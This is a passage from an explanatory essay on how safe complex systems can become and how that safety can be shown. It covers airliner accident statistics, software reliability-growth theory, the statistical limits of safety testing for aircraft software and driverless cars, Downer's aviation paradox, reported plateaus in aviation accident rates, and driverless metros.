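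The preliminary report on the crash found that the engines' fuel switches had moved to the cutoff position but did not establish why, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). The final report still had no publication date in late November 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026). Airbus's definition of an accident covers technical faults and mistakes but not deliberate acts, so whether the crash is counted will depend on the cause given in the final report.

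The gap between generations 3 and 4 is too large to be due to chance alone. Generation 3 made perhaps 130 million flights in the same ten years, so its rate of 0.14 corresponds to about 18 fatal accidents. If both generations had the same underlying risk, a split as uneven as 18 to six in generation 4's favour would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, and this remains true if the Ahmedabad crash is added. Generation 4 aircraft almost certainly have fewer fatal accidents per flight, but it is uncertain how many fewer and how much of the difference is due to the aircraft themselves.

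### How a single generation improves

An aircraft type or a computer program can also become safer during its own lifetime, as users run into its faults and its makers remove them. Engineers call this reliability growth. Hall's *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (2008) describes it for prototypes of complex systems as a cycle of discovering how the system fails, analysing the failure and correcting the design. The same cycle continues after the system enters service.

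In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) calculate how unreliable a program can still be after a given amount of use. They assume that the program starts with N faults, that people use it in much the same way throughout, that its makers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that removing one fault does not affect the others.

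Take a single fault that causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it has caused no failure after t hours, and is therefore still in the program, is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is its own rate multiplied by the probability that it is still there:

contribution = λ · e^(−λt)

A fault with a high λ would do great damage, but it has almost certainly gone. A fault with a very low λ has probably survived but does little damage. The worst fault lies somewhere in between. To find it, we differentiate the contribution with respect to λ and set the result to zero:

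(1 − λt) · e^(−λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t

The worst fault, then, is one that causes a failure on average once in the time the program has already run. Putting λ = 1/t back into the formula gives a contribution of 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate. With N faults, the program's expected failure rate after time t is therefore at most

N / (e·t)

The following figures illustrate the calculation for one fault after a million hours of use.

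| Average time between failures from this fault | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 90 |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 10 |

If the program began with 100 faults, its failure rate after a million hours is at most 100 / (2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours. It reaches that level only if all 100 faults have the worst possible rate. In real programs, some faults show up daily and others once in a lifetime, so the true rate is usually lower. In Bishop and Bloomfield's example, where the faults' rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is about four times the true rate. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, uses a more realistic spread of rates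 to derive a tighter bound.

The bound keeps falling towards zero as operating hours accumulate, but with diminishing returns, since ten times the safety takes ten times the experience. For 100 faults, it is 3.7 failures per million hours after ten million hours, and 3.7 per ten million after a hundred million. A large fleet gains experience quickly, provided that a repair prompted by one failure reaches every copy. Even so, bringing the bound for 100 faults down to one failure per billion hours would take 37 billion hours. According to Boeing, the world's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. At that rate, it would take about 470 years, or nearly five years if only one fault remained.

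### Whether the theory survives practice

Bishop and Bloomfield tested the bound on data from real programs. In an experiment with three versions of the same program, which contained 31 different faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. The one that fell far short came from a fault that an earlier repair had introduced. In data from telephone exchanges, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum. It dropped again after long use, apparently because new exchanges had come into service and their operators used the software differently.

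A change in use is a serious problem for the theory, because a program that has run for a million hours in one setting may have hardly run in another. Faults that only matter in the new setting will not have caused failures yet. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to jump after such a change and then settle as operating time accumulates. Poor diagnosis also slows progress. If engineers need to see five failures before they can identify a fault, the bound is five times as high.

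Faulty repairs add fewer faults than one might expect. If one repair in ten introduces a new fault, 100 original faults lead to about ten more, whose repairs lead to about one more, and so on, for a total of about 111. Users eventually find the added faults too, so the accident rate can still fall toward zero.

Constant upgrades, however, keep adding faults no matter how many the makers remove. Suppose that a company releases an upgrade with ten new faults every 100,000 hours. Just before the next release, the latest ten alone can contribute up to 10 / (e × 100,000) failures per hour, or about 3.7 per 100,000 hours. This bound equals the one for the original 100 faults after a million hours, and it will be just as high after a billion hours. The company can lower it only by releasing upgrades less often or by putting fewer faults into each one.

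A 1984 study of faults in IBM's software by Edward Adams, a researcher at the company, suggests why the last stage of improvement is so slow. A few faults caused most of the trouble, and users met them early. Many of the rest were so rare that a single customer would have to run the software for thousands of years, on average, before meeting a particular one. IBM knew about them only because so many customers ran the same program. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use will appear about once a year among 5,000 customers.

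For any one customer, repairing such a fault may do more harm than good. Suppose the repair has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a new fault that causes a failure every ten years. The repair then prevents 0.0002 failures a year but adds an expected 0.001, five times as many. Adams concluded that the few frequent faults were worth removing in advance, but that the typical customer would do better to leave most faults found after long use until they caused trouble.

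Many very rare faults can also make an accident rate appear to have reached a floor. If a system has 10,000 faults, each of which causes one failure in ten billion hours, together they cause one failure per million hours. After a billion hours of use, about 90 per cent of the faults remain, so the failure rate has fallen by only a tenth. This resembles Amalberti's problem of accidents that have too little in common to learn from.

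The theory also covers only faults that someone can remove for good. Airliners still meet birds, storms and other aircraft, and crews still make mistakes. Warning systems can make the resulting accidents rarer, but no repair removes their causes the way correcting a line of code removes a bug. Reliability growth is therefore a reason to expect steady progress against design faults, but not against every cause of accidents.

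A new generation may have a higher accident rate at first, because its design has undiscovered faults and no service experience, while the one it replaces has had decades of repairs. Airbus's latest rates provide little evidence about this early period, because generation 4 had already been in service for 28 years when the ten-year average began. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within two years of entering service, both involving the same new automatic control function. Two crashes are too few to establish its long-run rate, but they show that a newer aircraft can have a fault that its predecessor did not.

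## The view that very high safety cannot be established in advance

Amalberti and the engineers who disagree with him argue about how safe a system can become. Other researchers ask how anyone could tell in advance, since regulators have to decide whether to approve a system before it carries passengers.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose that a machine fails at a constant but unknown average rate of p per hour, and that it runs for n hours without failing. As with a single software fault, the probability of a clean run that long is e^(−pn). To find an upper limit on p at the usual 95 per cent confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

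e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a machine runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, statisticians can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours on average. They call this the rule of three because the test must last three times as long as the claimed average time between failures. The multiplier rises to 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence, or to 4.7 for 95 per cent confidence if one failure occurs during the test.

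Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. One machine would need 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand copies would need 342 years. All the world's jets, flying as much as they did in 2025, would need 38 years. The rule applies only if the tests resemble real service and nobody alters the machine in the meantime.

### Where one in a billion comes from

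Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, traces the aviation target to the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s. Older rules prescribed specific design features, such as guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Such rules were too restrictive for a landing system with many interacting parts, so regulators began to limit how often a system could fail and left the design to the manufacturer. Concorde, which also had complex new systems, accelerated the change.

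The number comes from a rough calculation that uses two round-number assumptions. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flying hours. Regulators assumed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or four per ten million hours. They wanted new aircraft to do better, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours. They also assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the limit equally among them gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

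The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system failing at this rate has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, we would expect ten catastrophes in the same fleet over that period.

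### Why software is hard to verify

Software fails when a particular combination of inputs triggers a design mistake. Engineers can measure how metal parts wear out, and can make a beam thicker than necessary if they are unsure of it, but software does not wear out and usually has no equivalent of extra thickness.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but the two NASA researchers noted that budgets for such equipment rarely allow more than ten. Testing faster than real time helps only if the program is mostly idle in service. A program that receives one input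 a month and handles it in a tenth of a second could complete the tests in 16 days, but flight controls handle ten or more inputs every second.

They also tried to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults. In an earlier experiment, researchers had repaired six programs one fault at a time and recorded how often each version failed. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If every later repair also cut the failure rate by about three quarters, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault before meeting the target ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

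Engineers often get around the limits of testing by using backups. If two units each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Fault trees and similar forecasting methods apply this reasoning to whole systems. The reasoning depends on the failures being independent, but a common cause may disable both units.

Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish independence either. In their example, three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once per 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose two versions fail together once per ten million hours, perhaps because their programmers made the same mistake. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the engineers would believe the system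 is more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could fill the gap, such as the past record of the development method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next program falls short. Few methods have even that record, because nobody can confirm that a program is ultra-reliable until it has been in service for a very long time. They also considered mathematical proof, which can show that a program matches a written description of what it should do. But the proof may contain an error, and the description may leave out something important about the real world.

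Littlewood and Strigini concluded that all this evidence together would still fall well short of what some systems required. They suggested designing plants and vehicles so that no single program has to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers already could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 tests without a failure to support that figure, which is feasible. Aviation regulators instead kept the strict target for the aircraft but set no numerical limit for software errors, and judged the software by how carefully its makers had developed it.

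Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their message still valid about twenty years later. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the simulation was accurate and could detect a wrong answer. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a universal limit. Engineers may be able to establish a level of safety for a protection system with a few lines of code that they cannot establish for air traffic control, which depends on a vast network of programs.

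Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with what Littlewood and Strigini say about modest targets. It also conflicts with Butler and Finelli less than the titles suggest, because their argument concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

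### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table also gives the distances for less serious events and for more ambitious claims.

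| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure a rate at this level to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that cars 20% safer than humans really are safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

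The last row assumes 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance that the test detects the difference. The hundred cars would take about 500 years to complete a test of 11 billion miles. We would expect about 99 people to die during the test, compared with 124 if humans drove the same distance.

Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They also assume the cars stay the same, but every software update can make earlier miles weaker evidence of how safe the cars are now.

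The mileages in the columns for injuries and crashes are more achievable, because a large company can drive a few million miles, or even a few hundred million. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the crashes are about as severe as those of human drivers, and driverless cars could have fewer small collisions than human drivers and still occasionally make a disastrous mistake at high speed. Companies such as Waymo have since driven many miles carrying passengers, but that evidence became available only after service began.

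### How much earlier evidence can add

The rule of three doesn't use what the engineers knew before the test, but Bayesian statistics does. The engineers first state how probable they think each possible failure rate is (their prior), then shift those probabilities towards the rates that best explain the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini start with the case in which the engineers have no idea what the failure rate is. If they treat every rate as equally plausible, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

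t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance that it will run for another million hours without one is only about 0.1 per cent.

For the same test to raise that chance to 50 per cent, the engineers must already put it at 45.8 per cent in one of Littlewood and Strigini's solutions, so the test adds only 4.2 percentage points. In a second solution, with a firmer prior, they start at 49.9 per cent and the test adds almost nothing.

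So the prior has to be good, but engineers can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the invented details of a prior can determine the answer when a test produces few failures or none. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the safety claim the least support.

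For a test with no failures, we can work out this worst case directly. Let p be the rate the regulator requires, g the engineers' stricter goal and θ their confidence that they have met the goal. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at g, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where the system is too dangerous but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After n clean miles, the odds that the system meets the requirement are

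θ / (1 − θ) · e^((p − g)n)

For 95 per cent confidence, the odds must be at least 19 to 1. In the table, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and g is a tenth of that.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

With an initial confidence of 50 per cent, the method requires an even longer test distance than the rule of three, because it assumes the worst about everything the engineers have not specified. With 94 per cent, the distance falls by more than nine tenths. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that fairly high initial confidence could make the necessary testing feasible.

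The method helps much less with aircraft software. Suppose the requirement is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the goal is 10⁻¹⁰, and the engineers are 90 per cent confident that they have met the goal. They still need 830 million failure-free hours. A test of 10,000 hours would improve the odds by less than one part in 100,000, so almost all of the final confidence has to come from the prior.

### The aviation paradox

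Airliners nevertheless turn out about as safe as their regulators predict. The A320 is one example. *Design for Validation* quotes a senior official at the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the A320, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. According to the paper, there were many signs that relying on such software was premature. The A320 family has since become one of the safest airliner families in Boeing's accident figures.

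In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Bristol, tries to explain why such predictions succeed. He begins with the reasons they should fail. A test is useful only if it resembles real service in every way that matters, and nobody can list all those ways. For example, American regulators certify an engine by firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They insist on freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about the species, number and speed. A slightly unrealistic test is good enough for most products, but even a small mismatch can make a claim of one failure in a billion hours wrong.

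The mismatch has caused accidents. Two aircraft of the first jet airliner model, the de Havilland Comet, broke up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the corners of their windows. Pressure tests had failed to predict the cracks. Downer calls such a disaster an "epistemic accident", one that results from a mistaken belief built into the engineers' tests and calculations. His later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), develops the idea that these accidents can happen even when everyone has reasoned well from what they knew.

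His solution to the paradox is that regulators look at how earlier airliners have performed, check that the changes in a new one are unlikely to make matters worse, and expect about the same result. They do not really predict its safety from tests and models, although their paperwork suggests that they do. This works for three reasons. First, designs change slowly, so old records remain relevant. Manufacturers waited to adopt fly-by-wire controls and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades. Second, thousands of similar aircraft fly for most of the day, so rare faults come to light. Third, the industry investigates its accidents thoroughly, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and corrects what it finds.

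Millions of flights by similar aircraft give the industry the strong Bayesian prior that Littlewood and Strigini were looking for, but the record confirms less than Downer implies. At about two hours per flight, Airbus's rate for generation 4 aircraft is one fatal accident per 50 million hours, well below the limit of one per ten million for system failures alone. This supports the overall limit but not the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each failure condition. Generation 4 aircraft have flown roughly 600 million hours. If a failure has never occurred in that time, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at five per billion hours, five times the target.

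If Downer is right, other industries cannot copy aviation's methods and expect the same accuracy. He is mainly concerned with nuclear power. There were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011, and their designs varied far more than those of airliners. Even if each had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined operating hours would have been about a tenth of those needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the accidents had little bearing on plants of other designs. Downer points out that, by this reasoning, the accident-free years of one design have equally little bearing on another.

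His explanation depends on knowing in advance which changes are small, which is hard to judge. He treats fly-by-wire and composites as already well tried when they reached airliners, but he acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers saw composites as radical. Without an independent measure of novelty, we could label designs stable or radical according to whether they crashed. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software, and asked whether experience with automatic landing was relevant to fly-by-wire at all. The 737 MAX's faulty control function was one change to a design that dates from the 1960s.

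### What one Concorde crash can prove

Concorde is Downer's main example of what happens when designers abandon a proven design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of any airliner flying today. That speed required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

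Concorde's one crash in 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million, compared with Airbus's figure of 1.11 per million for generation 2 aircraft, which date from the same era. But one crash is consistent with an average of 0.025 to 5.6 crashes per 50,000 flights, so the true rate could have been as low as 0.5 per million or as high as 111. If Concorde had been as safe as a generation 2 aircraft, it would have had about a 5 per cent chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights. Even that figure makes the evidence against Concorde look stronger than it is, because writers looking for an example of risky innovation are more likely to choose an aircraft that crashed.

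The same statistics would have been no more informative the day before the accident. Almost 50,000 flights without a fatal crash give an upper limit of about 60 fatal crashes per million flights, more than fifty times the generation 2 rate. Concorde's record was too short to show whether its safety was excellent or terrible.

The cause of the crash is better evidence for Downer's theory than the crash rate. A tyre burst after hitting a strip of metal on the runway, debris ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire. Downer notes that Concorde's engines shared housings, which regulations forbid in other airliners, and that this contributed to the disaster. Regulators then grounded the fleet for more than a year until engineers had modified it. Under his theory, we would expect an aircraft's unusual features to contribute to accidents, though this one was also partly bad luck, because the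 metal strip came from another aircraft. He also mentions Concorde's Soviet counterpart, the Tu-144, which crashed twice and made only 55 passenger flights, but neither crash was on a passenger flight.

### Combining many kinds of evidence

Many safety engineers would reply that nobody should rely on tests alone. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as that a driverless car will cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and divides it into smaller claims about the sensors, the software, the backups and the operating domain. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as tests, proofs, simulations or the service record of similar systems. Critics can then find the weakest step and challenge it.

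Littlewood and Strigini calculate that combining evidence helps only modestly. A good development record gives a somewhat better prior, a test without failures improves it slightly, and the result is still far from 10⁻⁹. The separate pieces of evidence may also share a mistake. If the engineers have misunderstood how pilots will use a system, their proof, simulation and tests can all be wrong in the same way.

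A more promising approach is to argue that the software has no dangerous faults. If proofs and reviews justify 90 per cent confidence in this, the chance that the software ever causes a catastrophe is at most 10 per cent, however long the fleet flies. A system that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about the same chance of failing within 100 million hours, but this argument doesn't require engineers to show that the failure rate is so low. The risk is different, though, because faulty software might fail many times before anyone grounds the fleet. It is also unclear how engineers could justify the 90 per cent. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

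Companies can also put a system into service gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian inference to plan the stages. A company starts with a fleet small enough that even a pessimistic estimate of the failure rate implies few accidents. Each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger fleet or a longer period. Nobody has to establish the final level of safety in advance, but the first passengers face more uncertainty than later ones. This works better for cars than for nuclear reactors, because even one reactor can cause a disaster, while a company can begin with fifty cars on quiet streets.

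## Whether accident rates have levelled off in aviation, rail, medicine and road traffic

If Amalberti is right, the accident rate of a very safe industry should flatten and stay flat, whereas the engineers expect it to fall again after any plateau as better equipment spreads. Commercial aviation has kept records long enough to compare the two predictions, and observers have reported at least twice that its accident rate had levelled off.

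### Two announced plateaus in aviation

Hart (2004), who worked on safety at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote in *Stuck on a Plateau* that the worldwide rate of fatal airline accidents had fallen for about 30 years and then stayed "stubbornly constant" for many years. His office had noticed the same levelling off in other kinds of transport, health care, chemical manufacturing and nuclear power, though he gave no accident rates for them.

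His explanation resembles Amalberti's. These industries have so many backups that several things must go wrong together before anyone is hurt, which leaves no single weak point to fix. The usual response to an accident, blaming or retraining the last person to make a mistake, had stopped lowering the rate. But Hart thought the rate could fall again if airlines collected reports of small problems from front-line staff and shared them with one another. One obstacle was that staff who reported a problem risked punishment, publicity, prosecution or a lawsuit. He thought the lack of tools for finding the few useful reports in a mass of data was an even bigger obstacle.

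Around 2011 the trade magazine Flight International also reported a plateau. It wrote that airline safety had improved in every decade from 1903 to 2003, but that accident numbers and rates had now failed to fall for eight years in a row. It blamed countries that still waited for accidents or new regulations before acting. This account doesn't fit well with Hart's view that the rate had already been flat for years by 2004, because Flight International described a burst of improvement in the 1990s and a halt only after 2003.

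*Airline Safety & Losses Annual Review 2024* (2025), from the aviation data company Cirium, gives a longer series, which covers jets and turboprops with more than 14 seats and excludes acts of violence. It reports an average of 40.0 fatal accidents a year in the 1970s, 33.1 in the 1980s and 37.9 in the 1990s. The average then fell to 27.4 in the 2000s, 15.3 in the 2010s and 7.2 in 2020–24. The number of accidents stayed roughly flat for three decades while the number of flights grew, and started to fall at about the time Hart was writing.

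The largest drop in Cirium's yearly figures came between the first and second halves of the 2010s. There were 50 fatal accidents from 2015 to 2019, an average of 10.0 a year. The average for the whole decade was 15.3, so the years 2010 to 2014 must have averaged 20.6. If risk and traffic had stayed constant, the chance of the decade's 153 accidents being split this unevenly would be less than 1 in 10,000. The plateau that Flight International described ended within a few years of the announcement.

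Boeing's figures, which cover only jets, also show a decline. The Flight Safety Foundation gives Boeing's total for 2006–2015 as 65 fatal accidents. Boeing counts 31 for 2016–2025, although departures rose by 22 per cent, so the rate per departure fell by about 60 per cent. Including the Ahmedabad crash, which Boeing omits, would barely change the comparison.

### The risk to a passenger since 1968

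Arnold Barnett, a professor of management at MIT, measures safety as the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will be killed on it. His figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The table combines results from his 2020 paper and a 2024 paper he wrote with Jan Reig Torra, as given in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Boardings per passenger killed | Improvement on the previous period |
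|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell by about 7 per cent a year throughout, which halves it every decade. The last improvement looks small only because the final period is half as long as the others. Barnett takes the steady decline as evidence against an irreducible level of risk.

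Barnett's figures show no plateau around 2004, but Hart and Flight International could still be right. They were looking at accidents, while Barnett counts deaths, which also depend on how many people are on board and how many survive. A pause from 2003 to 2011 would also have been split between two of Barnett's periods, and improvement before and after it could have hidden it.

A steady fall in risk of 7 per cent a year also differs from diminishing returns as usually defined, because each halving took about as long as the last. But each halving took more flying. Paul Hayes, Cirium's director of safety, estimates that airlines carried 1.5 billion passengers in 1990 and 5 billion in 2024. If experience makes flying safer and traffic keeps growing, the risk can still halve every ten years even as each flight adds less to safety. Improvement would then slow once traffic stopped growing.

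Barnett's comparison of countries is stronger evidence against a floor. In the safest group, which included the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, one passenger died per 33.1 million boardings in 2008–17, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*. In the most dangerous group, it was one per 1.2 million, about the risk that the safest countries had 40 or 50 years earlier. Some countries' death rates were already far below the world's average, so that average did not reflect a limit on how safe airliners could be.

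The safest countries kept improving too. In 2018–22, the risk in both the safest and the middle group was about one death per 80 million boardings. But a single crash can change that figure a lot, because it is based on seven accidents with 153 deaths, 123 of them in one crash in China. Another crash of that size would have raised the risk to one death per 44 million boardings.

### What ended the plateau

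Barnett's 2020 paper offered no causal explanation. In 2024 he suggested a mixture of extensive training, the work of American regulators and accident investigators, and technology such as systems that warn pilots of other aircraft. Airbus credits a similar mixture. The journalist David Learmount gives better engineering as a primary reason in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, along with electronics that show crews more information in a more intuitive form.

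All these changes happened over the same decades, so the industry's accident rate cannot show how much each one contributed. The best evidence for any one of them is that flights into terrain nearly disappeared as airlines installed warning systems, because this connects one device with one kind of accident. No evidence as specific links the fall in accidents to the shared reports that Hart proposed, although they may have helped investigators learn which devices and procedures were needed.

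It is also hard to tell how much audits improve safety. In about 2011, Flight International said it was too early to credit IATA's safety audit, which every member airline must pass, with improving safety. In 2025, according to IATA (2026), audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55. Airlines able to pass an audit were probably safer to begin with, so the audit accounts for at most this difference, and perhaps for much less.

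The record therefore suggests that neither the 2004 nor the 2011 accident rate was the lowest possible. It only partly supports the engineers' view, because better aircraft were one of several changes.

### Whether the last ten years are flat

Learmount, who has compiled Flight International's annual safety review for 45 years, now describes the past decade's figures as fairly constant around the best level in history. FlightGlobal, the magazine's website, lists these numbers of fatal accidents, which include deliberate acts:

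| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | 14 | 22 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 16 | 11 |

The first five years had 73 accidents and the last five had 60. If risk were constant and traffic equal, we would expect 66 or 67 in each half. If risk were still halving every decade, we would expect about 78 and 55. The actual split is almost halfway between the two, and chance alone typically shifts the count in each half by about six, so constant risk and halving risk both remain plausible. The pandemic also cut traffic in both halves, which makes the comparison rougher.

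Death rates don't show whether progress has stopped either, because a single crash can change them so much. Barnett's figure for 2018–22 is equivalent to 73 deaths per billion boardings, and a fall of 7 per cent a year would have brought it to about 53 by 2024–25. ICAO's totals for those two years give about 72, which looks like a plateau, but excluding the Ahmedabad crash reduces that to about 45, which looks like faster progress than before. Cirium makes the same point about 2024, when 179 of the year's 275 deaths came from a crash in South Korea on 29 December. Cirium would have called 2024 another good year if that crash had happened three days later.

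Non-fatal accidents are much more common than fatal ones, so chance affects their rate less, but that rate is a poor guide to the rate of fatal accidents. Of the 36 jet accidents that Boeing lists for 2025, ten were tail strikes, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway. About 10 per cent of accidents in the past decade killed anyone, compared with 29 per cent since 1959. IATA's accident rates for 2024 and 2025, 1.42 and 1.32 per million flights, are above the five-year average of 1.27. ICAO's accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, then fell to 2.2.

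Changes in definitions also affect reported accident rates. IATA first reported 46 accidents for 2024, a rate of 1.13, in a table reproduced by AviationPros. A year later, after revising its criteria, it reported 54 accidents for the same year. The 2025 rate is 17 per cent higher than the original 2024 rate, but 7 per cent lower in IATA's like-for-like comparison.

Inflation pushes the rate up more slowly. IATA counts an event as an accident if, among other things, the repairs cost more than $1 million, and it has not raised that threshold since 2005. The threshold is now worth about $600,000 in 2005 prices, so the statistics include damage that would once have been too slight to count. Safety could therefore have improved even if the accident rate stayed flat.

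IATA's five-year average for fatal accidents fell by more than a third between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025. At that pace the rate would halve in about 13 years, a somewhat slower decline than in Barnett's measure. If traffic was similar in the two periods, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. Airlines are probably still becoming safer, perhaps more slowly than before 2015, but a plateau that began in about 2015 would have produced much the same numbers.

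### Driverless metros

Metro lines with and without drivers do the same job in the same years, so they allow a comparison that aviation does not. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. By 2018, the International Association of Public Transport (UITP) counted about 1,000 km of fully automated line, or roughly 7 per cent of the world's metro network.

Between 2005 and 2014, metros with drivers had at least four collisions or derailments that killed people:

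| Year | City | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Valencia | 43 | The train took a curve at about twice the speed limit |
| 2006 | Rome | 1 | A train ran into another that was standing in a station |
| 2009 | Washington | 9 | The automatic control system failed to detect a stopped train |
| 2014 | Moscow | 24 | A train derailed at a badly secured set of points |

Driverless lines appear to have had no such accidents in those years, but they were too small a part of the network for this to be strong evidence that they are safer. If they had been equally dangerous per kilometre of line, we would have expected at most 0.3 accidents in the decade, and the chance of having none would have been at least 74 per cent.

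The causes of these accidents are more informative than their number. An automatic system that enforced the speed limit would have prevented the Valencia derailment, and one that kept trains apart would probably have prevented the Rome collision. Removing the driver would not have fixed the points in Moscow. In Washington, the train was already running automatically, and the operator on board braked too late. Driverless trains have also had fatal accidents since then. In Taichung, Taiwan, in 2023, a crane's boom fell from a building site onto the track and an automatic train hit it, killing a passenger.

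Collisions and derailments also cause few of the deaths on metros. Most are suicides and falls from the platform, and many driverless lines have platform doors that prevent both. These doors can also be fitted where trains have drivers. When the operator in Hong Kong did this on existing lines, suicides fell by about 60 per cent (Law et al., 2009). Driverless lines also tend to be newer, with modern signalling and track, so a lower death rate on them would not by itself show that automation reduced deaths.

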